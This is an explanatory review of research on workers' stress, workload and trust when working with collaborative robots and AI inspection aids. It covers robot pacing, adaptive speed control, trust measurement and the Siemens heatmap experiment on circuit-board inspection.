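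A common measure of heart-rate variability takes the differences between successive intervals between heartbeats, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give 54 milliseconds, while intervals of 700, 710, 695 and 705 give only 12. The lower value could reflect mental strain in an assembler, or only physical effort, such as carrying a box across the hall.

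### Why the measures disagree

*Multimodal Assessment of Cognitive Workload Using Neural, Subjective and Behavioural Measures* (Zakeri, Arif and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these measures in a single experiment. A cobot handed each participant a series of boxes, without waiting for anyone who fell behind. Each box showed an equation and the name of a colour, with the name printed in ink of a different colour. Participants had to sort the box by the ink colour if the equation was correct and by the word if it was not.

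Each participant did eight rounds in about an hour. The researchers used a robot with a payload of either 3 or 5 kilograms, moving at 0.6 or 1 metre per second. In half the rounds, the participant also had to press a pedal at every beep, which came every half second to a second. Thirteen students and company staff took part, but the researchers discarded the data of four because of poor quality.

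Questionnaire scores differed significantly only between rounds with beeps and rounds without, so they did not isolate the effect of speed. One slow round with beeps scored higher than a fast round without them. The EEG showed a difference between a slow and a fast round in one frequency band. The number of missed beeps did not differ significantly between any of the rounds. In the last round, which had the faster, stronger robot and the beeps, most participants missed fairly few. Zakeri and colleagues suggest that the participants had learned the task by then, or had stopped caring about the boxes and listened for the beeps instead. An engineer who looked only at missed beeps might therefore conclude that the most demanding round was easy.

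The researchers hope that brain signals may eventually replace questionnaires. Their best combination of signals accounted for about 65% of the variation in missed beeps, and another combination accounted for 34% of the variation in questionnaire scores. This is weak support for dropping the questionnaire, because the study had only nine participants and missed beeps, the measure the signals predicted best, did not distinguish between the rounds.

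The measures can also disagree when all of them work properly, because strain on the body is not always harmful. In *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* (2026), a task that needed continuous coordination with the robot was associated with somewhat higher bodily activation, but feedback that helped people time their movements also improved their performance. A manager who looked only at the heart signal might remove the coordination that made the work go well. A sensible minimum is therefore to combine a questionnaire with one measure taken during the task, and to ask the worker about any moment when the two disagree.

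### Robot speed, distance and task difficulty

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 46 studies published up to April 2024. The review does not combine the results statistically, because the studies differed too much in their tasks and measures.

Robots that move fast or come close tend to raise stress. Arai and colleagues found stronger stress responses in the skin when people worked 1 metre from a robot than at 1.5 or 2 metres. Koppenborg and colleagues had a robot move at 0.75 or 1.4 metres per second in a virtual factory, and participants reported more anxiety and a higher workload at the higher speed. But speed is hard to separate from predictability. Dehais and colleagues compared three ways for a robot to hand a person an object, and skin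 responses were strongest when the robot moved fast, did not plan its path around the person and could not detect whether they had grasped the object.

Bassi and colleagues suggest keeping robots below 0.5 metres per second where possible. The speeds they give for these experiments are all higher, so the studies support slowing robots down more clearly than they support the 0.5 figure. The suggestion still matters for cell design because contact limits can allow much higher speeds. They allow the 12-kilogram robot to hit a free hand at 1.35 metres per second, and the assembler may spend her shift expecting a blow even if it would not injure her. A half-metre swing takes one second at 0.5 metres per second, compared with about 0.4 seconds at 1.35.

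Clear signals from the robot reduced stress in several experiments. Arntz and colleagues added text panels, lights and gestures to a virtual robot arm, and participants reported less stress and frustration than with the plain arm. Difficult tasks increased stress, especially when people had to do two things at once. Brunzini and colleagues asked participants to replace an engine's oil filter while counting backwards, and reported a 54% change in stress. A time limit alone made no significant difference to how people felt.

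It is unclear whether working with a robot is more stressful than working with a person. Mariscal and colleagues found no significant difference in an assembly task, but Lagomarsino and colleagues observed more signs of stress when a robot helped than when a person did.

The evidence on factory work is thin. Of 1,031 participants, the review identifies only 61 as workers. Another 436 were students or researchers, and the studies did not specify an occupation for 514. Only two studies took place in real workplaces. In one, at a food company, most operators felt less stressed after the cobots arrived and considered them helpful. In the other, workers at manufacturing firms spent more time concentrating when they worked with cobots but often felt cut off from their surroundings.

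The laboratory studies probably overstate some effects and miss others. A student who is new to robots may be startled by movements that an assembler stopped noticing months ago, but the student does not face a quota, night shifts or the risk of losing a job. Bassi and colleagues mention job insecurity as a source of stress in their conclusions, although none of the individual results they describe concerns it. No study examined depression, and 19 of the 46 were too short to provide much evidence about lasting effects. The review is a good guide to which features of a station deserve attention, but a plant cannot use it to predict how much stress a cobot will cause over a year.

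### Who sets the pace

A slow-moving robot can still rush a worker if the next part is always waiting. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) separated pace from speed by keeping the robot's movement speed constant and varying only the start times of its movements.

Twenty people, 39 years old on average, each filled one row of a board with six coloured tiles while a robot filled the opposite row. Tiles facing each other had to match. Before placing a tile, the participant counted the letters T among some plus signs on its back and turned the tile so that the answer was on top. It fitted only if the count was right. Everyone had 90 seconds per board and completed ten boards in each of three conditions:

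- The person led, choosing which slot to fill next, and the robot copied the colour on the other side.
- The robot led slowly, placing a tile and then waiting for the person to match it.
- The robot led fast, working one tile ahead, so that the person always had another tile to match.

The participants rated all five kinds of demand on the questionnaire lower when they led than when the fast robot led. Slowing the robot significantly reduced only mental demand and time pressure. Leading did not slow the participants down. They placed a tile every 6.8 seconds when they led, compared with 7.5 seconds when they followed the fast robot and 8.5 seconds when they followed the slow one.

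The results for mental demand and time pressure are the most convincing, because only they remain significant in the comparison between leading and following the fast robot after a strict correction for testing five scales. Participants also rated physical demand lower when they led, although they handled the same tiles, which suggests that a general impression of the task influenced all the ratings. Some of the reduction in workload may also have come from having less to watch. Participants had to watch the robot to find out what to do when it led, but could ignore it when they led because the board showed which colour went where.

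Van Dijk and colleagues explain their findings with the demand-control model, which the sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979. In this model, strain depends on how much a job demands and how much control the worker has over how to meet those demands. Strain is greatest when demands are high and control is low. If the worker has plenty of control, the same demands can make the job active and instructive, because she can change her approach when something goes wrong.

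The assembler fits five heat sinks a minute, so she has 12 seconds for each. If the arm presents one every 12 seconds, a screw that jams for five seconds makes her late for the next part, and she has to rush to catch up. If the arm waits until she reaches for the part, the same jam delays her but does not put her behind the arm. A tray with room for three heat sinks would let her fall up to 36 seconds behind without holding up the arm. All three arrangements can have the same average output, but only the last two let her absorb a short delay. But being able to set the arm's speed is of little use to her if the hourly quota leaves only one workable setting.

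Other studies support letting people control the robot's speed. Bassi and colleagues report that when people had this control, Gualtieri and colleagues found less stress and Fraboni and colleagues found a lower mental workload. Messeri and colleagues found that stress was highest when the robot set its pace purely to make people more productive.

Letting people decide how to divide tasks with a robot can also increase their mental effort. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 participants make goods with a robot. A support system divided the tasks, participants could revise the system's plan, or participants divided the tasks themselves. Those who decided for themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. Participants tended to be less satisfied when they had no influence. A lower workload score is therefore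 not always better, since some of the effort goes into decisions that people want to make. In a workplace study of 25 workers (EAPRIL, *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction*, 2022), participants also liked deciding who did what, and they felt more in control and more competent when they could.

People do not always want more control. Van Dijk and colleagues cite two studies in which participants preferred a robot that took more initiative, but in both the robot's initiative clearly improved performance, for example by saving time. Bassi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who operated the robot entirely by hand reported a higher workload than those who had assistance. The assembler benefits from deciding when the arm comes and how fast, but having to steer it through every movement would add to the assembler's work.

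Working with a slow robot can also be stressful. In the task described in *Socially interactive industrial robots* (2025), a robot moving as fast as European safety rules allowed needed about 50 seconds for its share of an assembly, while the worker needed about 25 for hers. She would spend the other 25 seconds of every cycle waiting, which can become boring and frustrating. Giving her other work meanwhile, or moving some of the robot's steps to her, would help more than slowing the robot further.

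Billing and colleagues infer from the tile experiment that a lower workload also makes accidents less likely, because people make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because nobody measured accidents, and participants had to correct their errors on the spot when a miscounted tile did not fit. Each condition also lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas Karasek's model concerns strain that builds up in a job over months and years. A plant would have to follow its own workers to measure that strain.

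### Robots that adapt to the worker's state

Instead of giving the worker a dial, some engineers want the robot to detect her state and choose the speed itself. Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots*, built such a system with eye-tracking glasses, which contain small cameras. It speeds the arm up when the worker looks at it, on the assumption that she can then avoid a collision. The arm's normal speed is multiplied by

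m − 3(m − 1)x² + 2(m − 1)x³

Here m is the highest speed multiplier allowed, and x is the distance from her point of gaze to the gripper, as a fraction of the distance to the edge of her field of view. With m set to 2, the arm moves at twice its normal speed when she looks straight at the gripper, at 1.5 times normal speed when the gripper is halfway to the edge, and at normal speed when it is out of sight.

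A second version also adjusts m after each finished product, multiplying the extra speed by the worker's normal pupil width divided by her current one. If her pupils are 10% wider than normal, which the system treats as a sign of higher workload, m falls from 2 to 1.91.

The team tested both versions with 26 people, half of them students, who built wooden boxes with the robot. Each participant built six boxes in each condition, in random order.

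| Average result | Fixed speed | Gaze | Gaze and pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per box | 143 s | 121 s | 117 s |
| Assembly errors | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Spread of gaze, relative to a trial box | 1.065 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| Smoothness of teamwork, rated 1 to 7 | 5.63 | 6.19 | 6.22 |
| Acceptance, rated 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 4.20 |

The full system cut the time per box by 18%. The gaze rule alone achieved about 85% of that gain, so the pupil measurement, which was meant to respond to workload, added little. The differences in errors were not significant, and those in acceptance were borderline.

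The claim that workload fell is less secure. The researchers did not use the NASA-TLX. They inferred workload from gaze entropy, which measures how evenly the gaze spreads over different areas:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time spent looking at area i. Somebody who divides her gaze equally among four areas scores 2, while somebody who spends 70% of the time on one and 10% on each of the others scores 1.36. There is some support for the measure. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Characterizing Mental Workload in Physical Human-Robot Interaction Using Eye-Tracking Measures*, gaze entropy and pupil width were the most sensitive and reliable signs of workload. But Manzardo's robot rewarded people for looking at it, and the participants knew that its behaviour might depend on their gaze. If they learned to watch the gripper to make it hurry, their entropy could have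 fallen without any change in workload.

The system also lets the arm move faster than the contact limits allow. The team had already set its normal speeds, up to 0.73 metres per second, to the highest that ISO/TS 15066 allowed for the task. The gaze rule could double those speeds, and the second version could triple them. Under the spring model behind the limits, doubling the speed doubles the force of a blow. Manzardo and colleagues judged the remaining risk tolerable because an attentive person is less likely to be hit. But a worker can look at an arm while thinking about something else. A plant could use the same idea more safely by treating the permitted speed as the maximum and slowing the arm when the worker looks away.

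With a fixed camera, workers don't need to wear the glasses. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, used a depth camera to follow the worker's head, upper body and hands. Their software works out whether the worker is attending to the assembly, the parts store, the instructions or the robot. It then combines the time spent on the first three with how often the worker switches between areas and how long the worker hesitates. It counts hesitation as the time the worker's hands stay nearly still during an unfinished step with the robot.

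Ten university participants, about 22 years old on average, assembled a gearbox at three levels of difficulty. Their questionnaire scores rose by about a quarter from the easiest level to the hardest, so the levels differed in workload. Xiong and colleagues report no test of whether the camera's score rose with them across the group. Instead, they compared the camera's score with heart signals and found a significant association in seven of the nine people with complete data. They did not report how strong the associations were, or whether a higher camera score went with more strain or less.

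Xiong and colleagues stress that the camera detects only behaviour. The same behaviour can have different causes. The assembler's hands may be still because she is unsure when to take the part, or because the robot arm is late. The researchers suggest that a robot could respond to hesitation by slowing the handover. If the assembler was only waiting, a slower handover would make her wait longer, and the system would record more hesitation. The researchers have not yet tested whether adapting the robot to the camera's score helps workers.

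Systems based on heart signals have somewhat better evidence. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot adjusted its speed to both the user's stress and the user's pace. Productivity stayed good, and stress was lower than with a fixed speed or with a robot that followed only the pace. This shows that adaptation can help in a laboratory, but factory workers may not be less stressed after months with such a robot, particularly if the sensors make them feel watched.

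Before buying a system that adjusts the robot automatically, a plant should compare it with a robot whose speed the worker sets herself. Manzardo and colleagues did not include that condition. A manual dial works without glasses, a camera or heartbeat records, but automatic adjustment may suit beginners better. Fant-Male and Pieters describe another experiment in which people with robot experience were happy to set the speed and distance themselves, while novices preferred the system to choose. A new assembler could start with automatic settings and switch to the dial once she knows the station.

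## Trust in robots and AI advice, and how it is measured

A new assembler who lets an automatic system choose a robot arm's speed relies on that system before she knows how well it works. She can't inspect its software, so she has to go by a general sense that it will help her and not hurt her. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research on robots builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable.

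### How trust relates to reliance

Trust is a worker's attitude toward the machine, and reliance is whether he follows, checks or overrules it. Lee and See distinguish the two because reliance also depends on things other than trust. An inspector who distrusts the AI score may still follow it because he has only four seconds per board. A colleague who trusts it fully may check every board because his supervisor insists.

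People's confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on automation. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and little trust in the automation. Errors by a navigation aid deterred drivers more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. An experienced inspector may therefore stop using an AI aid sooner than a novice would after the same mistake.

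Lee and See name three grounds for trust:

- **Performance** is what the machine does and how reliably. The assembler may have seen the arm stop every time she came close.
- **Process** is how the machine works. She may know that a scanner near the floor triggers the stop, so it responds to her legs and not to her head.
- **Purpose** is why the designers built the machine, and whether the plant uses it for that. The arm's contact limits, for example, are meant for blunt surfaces and not for a heat sink with sharp fins.

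A worker who knows only a robot arm's past performance can judge it in situations she has already seen, but has little basis for judging it in new ones.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

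If the assembler trusts the robot arm too much, she might lean over the bench while the arm is moving, because it has always stopped harmlessly against her hand. At the speed allowed near a free hand, the arm could hit her face with about ten times the permitted force. If she trusts it too little, she might stand back and stretch for each heat sink, which brings back the long reach that the robot was supposed to remove.

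An inspector who trusts an AI model too much may pass a cracked joint because the model gave it a low risk score. One who trusts it too little may stop reading the scores after a few false alarms and miss a crack that the model flagged correctly.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb produced the best-known questionnaire for factory robots in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration* (2016). They first interviewed 21 people who had taken steel pipes from two robots, and all 21 mentioned how the robots moved. They then wrote 24 statements, which 155 people rated after an assembly task with one of three robots. Statistical analysis reduced the list to ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5.

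| Part of the scale | Statements | Example | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cooperation | 4 | "I was comfortable the robot would not hurt me" | 0.80 |
| Robot and gripper reliability | 4 | "I knew the gripper would not drop the components" | 0.71 |
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" (reversed) | 0.61 |

The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer related statements in similar ways. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The motion part is the weakest by this measure, although every interviewee had mentioned motion. It also has only two statements, so it has little effect on the total score. A worker who gives the worst answer to both and the best answer to the other eight still scores 42 out of 50.

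The 155 participants came from two universities, and Charalambous and colleagues call for testing the scale with people who know industrial robots well. The scale also doesn't suit an inspection screen, because four of its statements concern the gripper. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) measured trust in an AI aid in manufacturing with more general statements, such as "I can trust the Artificial Intelligence System", and separately asked how likely the system was to make a bad estimate.

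*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares the industrial scale with a general robot scale on which people estimate, for example, what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The general scale mainly measures how well people think the robot performed, while the industrial scale is closer to how they felt beside it. Both scales, like the workload questionnaire, rely on memory, so neither shows when trust changed.

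Researchers can gauge trust at a given moment from behaviour, such as how close someone lets a robot come, whether she hands a task over to it, or how often an inspector checks a board that an AI model has passed. *What Are We Measuring?* (2026) describes an experiment with a domestic robot in which the distance at which people felt comfortable shrank as their trust grew. But behaviour also has other causes. The layout of the bench fixes how close an assembler stands, and an inspector may skip a check because he is behind schedule.

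Bodily signals capture reactions even sooner. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robotic limbs moving close to the body, measured skin conductance as the limb approached and used a questionnaire afterwards to record people's considered judgement. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that among control-room operators with an AI aid, those who reported more trust had a lower pulse and reacted faster. These signals can be ambiguous, because a low pulse and a fast reaction could come from an operator who has good reason to trust the advice or from one who has stopped reading it.

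### Why a higher score is not always better

A trust score means little unless it is compared with the machine's reliability. A score of 48 out of 50 is a good sign if a gripper never drops a part, but a bad sign if it drops one in fifty. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

A person's trust in an AI system can match its average accuracy and still be too high for some cases. Suppose the camera's model judges 98% of ordinary boards correctly but only 75% of boards with a new dark coating, which make up a tenth of production. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, so an inspector who believes it is right about 96% of the time on every board is almost exactly right on average. But he expects about one error in 25 on the dark boards, where the actual rate is one in four. Telling him about the coating would help more than a campaign to raise his trust,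 which would probably lead him to check those boards even less.

Lee and See say that trust has specificity when it distinguishes between a machine's functions and between situations. If inspectors use a model to check boards, a plant can test for specificity cheaply by asking them how often the model is right for each type of board, then comparing their answers with the model's results on boards whose faults are known.

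Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures. A detailed image showing a suspect joint in red might have the same effect on an inspector, whether or not it improves accuracy.

### Reliability and the type of failure

Reliability is among the strongest known influences on trust. According to Charalambous and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues analysed 29 earlier studies and found that trust depended most on the robot's performance and attributes, moderately on the task and surroundings, and little on the person's own characteristics.

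Lee and See report that trust drops steeply below a certain level of reliability, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system. People also tend to judge automation by its worst behaviour. If it starts out unreliable, they continue to trust it less even after it improves. This is a reason to fix a robot's early faults before workers depend on it, although workers who have never seen it fail may expect too much of it.

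The type of failure also matters. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after the first video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence in the coin counted as negative, so the scale ran from −5 to 5. The table shows how much the average changed after the first video.

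| What the robot did | Video ended there | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the bottle | −3.4 | +0.2 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Made no mistake | | +1.3 |

Differences between the five failures were only weakly significant after correction for multiple tests. If the robot later succeeded, the type of failure made no detectable difference. After two more successful videos, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, but those whose first video ended in failure remained somewhat less confident.

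This pattern is worrying for factories because the failures that people forgave most are among the hardest to notice. When the thermos went into the bin, 42% of viewers thought the robot had done its job. An assembler sees at once when a robot arm drops a heat sink, but if it smoothly hands her one of the wrong size, she may mount it and think no worse of the robot. The participants only watched videos and risked little money, so the numbers would probably be different at a real workbench.

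### Repeated failures and explanations

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested in person how repeated robot failures affect trust in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Each of 54 participants solved six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grasp one. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, and 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures did not lower it much further.

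In Tabatabaei's experiment, trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw the same failure recur and those who saw a new one each time, though those who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second. Lee and See, by contrast, report experiments in which a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one, because people can learn to work around a constant fault. Only 18 of Tabatabaei's participants saw the same failure repeatedly, six for each type of failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

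The robot's response to failure had a clearer effect. It either carried on without comment, played an apology saying that something might have gone wrong, or played an apology that named the fault. Both messages led to higher trust than silence after failed grasps and misplaced pieces, with no significant difference between them, but neither raised it significantly after a freeze.

The robot also corrected each fault it named, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair. But the vague message came without a repair, which suggests that acknowledging the fault helps by itself. Promising to do better is riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no comment.

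A robot's apology can restore an assembler's trust even if the gripper is as faulty as before. A message that the gripper did not close and the heat sink is still in the tray is more useful to her, because she then knows what to do next.

### Human-like framing

Some manufacturers give robots names or faces so that workers will accept them as partners. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, tested the effect of changing only how a robot was described. An industrial arm pointed out moves in a disk puzzle, and 51 participants carried them out while checking them against a printed solution. Half read that the robot was a colleague called Paul, and half read that it was a tool, model PR-5. After a faultless first round, the arm made one wrong move, which either broke an obvious rule of the puzzle or was a mistake that a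 person might also make.

After the arm made a single error, average trust fell from 84.75 to 64.31 out of 100, with no significant difference between Paul and PR-5. Ratings of reliability fell from 93.51 to 66.16. Participants had completed three puzzles in the first round, and each takes 15 moves, so the arm had pointed out at least 45 correct moves and its success rate was at least 98%. The rating isn't strictly a percentage of correct moves, but the fall still looks large for one error.

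The framing did change one part of trust, transparency, which means how easy the robot seemed to understand. Participants rated Paul 3.02 on a four-point scale and PR-5 2.59. Billing and colleagues suggest that this could make work safer, but the experiment gives little support for that because the two robots worked in the same way. Participants may have felt that they understood Paul better without knowing any more about it, which could lead a worker to predict its movements wrongly. The whole result is tentative because Roesler recruited fewer people than planned, and because participants did not rate Paul as more human-like, so the description may not have worked as intended.

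### Movement that people can anticipate

Robot designers distinguish between predictable and legible motion. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) calls motion predictable if someone who knows the task can anticipate it, and legible if the movement so far reveals where the robot is going. A straight path is predictable when an assembler knows that the arm will fetch a heat sink from the left tray. If the arm could go to either of two trays, an early swing to the left is more legible because she can tell sooner which tray it is heading for. Designers can score legibility as the probability that an observer would assign to the true target at each moment.

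An exaggerated swing takes longer, so making a robot's movements legible can reduce output. Billing and colleagues describe an alternative from Onnasch and colleagues, who gave a robot eyes that looked towards its next target. People's attention shifted to the target automatically, and the arm did not have to change its path. Eyes are a more useful human-like feature than a name, provided they always match the arm's movement.

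### Trust over weeks and months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its flaws. Tabatabaei and colleagues add that the system helped with planning and that its users learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. This looks like healthy growth in trust, because the users became better at judging when to step in.

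Familiarity alone can also raise trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions while its error rate stayed the same. Rising trust scores in the months after installation therefore don't prove that the machine has improved or that workers have learned its weak points.

Evidence from factories is scarcer. *Deploying Robots in a Production Environment* reports interviews with ten workers at a semiconductor factory and divides their experience into expectations before the robots arrived, a period of adjustment, and later consequences. A questionnaire in the first week would capture only the adjustment period.

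### Estimating trust from movement

Workers can't fill in a questionnaire every minute, so engineers have tried to infer trust from signals that a robot could measure during work. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) used body movements. Fourteen students and research staff held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. Each participant did this 16 times, with changes to the arm's speed, height and distance from them. From the second pour on, participants chose between the latest movement and their favourite so far, which gave 15 choices each and 210 in all.

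Motion sensors recorded how soon participants reacted, how far they moved their heads, whether they watched the task and how well their hand speed matched the robot arm's. The researchers also calculated how smooth and how curved the robot's path was. A combination of three machine-learning models used the changes in these measures to pick the preferred movement with 84.07% accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because the model predicted which of two movements someone preferred, and people may prefer a movement for reasons other than trust, such as speed. Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that these choices do not measure absolute trust. They also added 630 artificial examples to the 210 real ones, and labelled each artificial example according to the real ones most like it. They describe this step before they describe splitting the data into training and test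 sets. If they also worked in that order, some test examples were near copies of training examples, which made the test easier.

The most important limitation for a factory is that the paper reports no test on a person whose data the model had never seen. Differences between people would make such a test hard. One participant focused more on the task during movements they preferred, while another focused less, so applying one person's pattern to the other would give the wrong conclusion about preference. People did not reliably prefer smoother movements either, perhaps because some wanted the arm to be quick and direct. The method is promising for tuning a robot to someone who has already made many such choices, but there is no evidence yet that it can estimate a new person's trust.

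*PPTP* (2025) estimates trust from heart, skin and muscle signals, together with a measure of how well the collaboration is going. Combined with this performance measure, muscle signals gave 73.8% accuracy, heart signals 78.8%, and heart and skin signals together 80.2%. Adding the performance measure improved accuracy for several signal combinations. Since people tend to trust a robot that performs well, a plant should check how much the body sensors add to the task records it already has.

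### Whether a robot should adapt to trust

The argument for adapting a robot to each worker is that a nervous newcomer and an experienced colleague work best at different speeds and distances. Billing and colleagues describe a control system by Freire and colleagues that adjusts the robot's speed and distance to each worker's trust and preferences. The system is intended for taking products apart for recycling.

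Critics can object that trust should follow reliability. If a robot arm moves closer and faster when the assembler trusts it, then the more she overestimates its reliability, the smaller her safety margin. A robot designed to maximise trust could also do so through apologies and pleasant movements without becoming more reliable. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) partly addresses this objection by aiming for enough trust to do the task instead of repairing trust after every loss, but even that much trust is too high if the robot is unfit for the task.

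The objection is strong when the robot would reduce a safety margin in response to trust, but much weaker when it would increase the margin in response to distrust. As with robots that respond to gaze, signs of unease could slow the arm down, but signs of trust should never speed it up beyond its normal setting. However, a worker who only ever sees the arm moving slowly can't learn that its normal speed is safe unless she can raise the speed herself.

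*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) proposes that a humanoid robot estimate the probability of an accident from warning signs such as a slipping foot or a weakening grip, and move more cautiously as the probability rises. Wen calls one minus this probability "trust", but it measures the robot's estimated chance of avoiding an accident, not a worker's attitude. Wen has so far demonstrated the idea only in a simulated fall. If it works in practice, the robot would slow down when it became less reliable, even if the worker beside it still trusted it completely.

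## AI advice in quality inspection: when the worker adds accuracy

Inspectors whose trust in an AI model roughly matches its accuracy can still make inspection less accurate than the model would be alone. They add accuracy only if they correct more of the model's mistakes than they introduce, and a good model makes few mistakes. The best factory evidence comes from a Siemens electronics plant, where some workers saw only the model's score and others also saw the suspected defect's location on the board.

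### From picture to score and heatmap

Two kinds of model are common in inspection. A classifier, like the one at the imaginary plant, learns from pictures of products that people have labelled sound or faulty. An anomaly detector learns only from pictures of sound products and measures how much a new picture differs from them. It can therefore flag a fault that has never occurred before, but dust or a change in the light can reduce its performance.

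In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues describe an anomaly detector they used at Siemens. They gave it 200 pictures of circuit boards without defects, 50 for each of four products. The software compares each new picture with these using the structural similarity index, which measures how closely brightness, contrast and pattern match in small patches of two pictures and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. The researchers rescaled the index to a quality score from 0 to 100 and treated boards scoring below 90 as suspect.

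An average can hide a small defect. Suppose the picture has 10,000 patches and a missing component lowers the similarity in 50 of them from 1 to 0.2. The average falls only to 0.996. Rescaling can stretch such small differences over a wider range, but the inspector still gets a single number that doesn't show where the defect is. A heatmap shows the location by colouring the picture blue where the board matches sound boards and yellow to red where it differs.

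The cutoff is a separate choice, which depends on how many false alarms the plant will accept to catch one more defect. With a cutoff of 95, the same model would catch at least as many defects as with 90, but it would also flag at least as many sound boards.

A classifier's heatmap instead estimates which parts of the picture influenced the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that most papers on industrial inspection show heatmaps that highlight the right region without testing whether those pixels drive the prediction. An untested heatmap may still help the inspector find a defect, but he can't rely on it to learn why the model flagged the board.

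### The Siemens experiment

In the summer of 2021, 56 workers at the factory in Zug, Switzerland, each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of boards. Of these boards, 28 had missing, wrong or faulty components. All the workers saw the quality score and a picture of a defect-free board for comparison, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heatmap. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 meant a higher chance of a defect and that the model could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. After exclusions, 22 workers remained in the score-only group and 26 in the heatmap group. They had worked at Siemens for 13.8 years on average.

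The defect detection rate is the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of good boards that the worker approves. It is a better measure than plain accuracy here because a worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of the boards but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap | Model alone |
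|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards approved (calculated) | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow them down. Nineteen of the 26 workers who had the heatmap did better than the model alone. Workers who had only the score did worse, on average, than the model alone.

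The workers with heatmaps and the model each caught about 26 of the 28 defective boards, but not the same ones. The workers overruled almost all of the model's wrong advice, so they must usually have caught the two defective boards it missed. To end up with the same total, they must also have approved about two defective boards that the model had flagged. Workers with only the score approved between four and five such boards.

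A likely reason is that an inspector who sees a low score has to find the fault himself within a few seconds. If he finds nothing, he may conclude that the model is wrong. A plant could require a second look whenever an inspector approves a flagged board. This would target the defects that the Siemens workers let through, and it would add little work because few boards are involved.

### The break-even rule

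Let a be the share of boards on which the model is correct, p the share of correct advice that the worker follows, and q the share of wrong advice that he overrules. There are only two possible decisions, so overruling wrong advice always gives the right one. The accuracy of worker and model together is

pa + q(1 − a)

The model alone has accuracy a, so the worker adds accuracy only if

q(1 − a) > (1 − p)a

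The left side is the share of boards on which he corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which he introduces a mistake.

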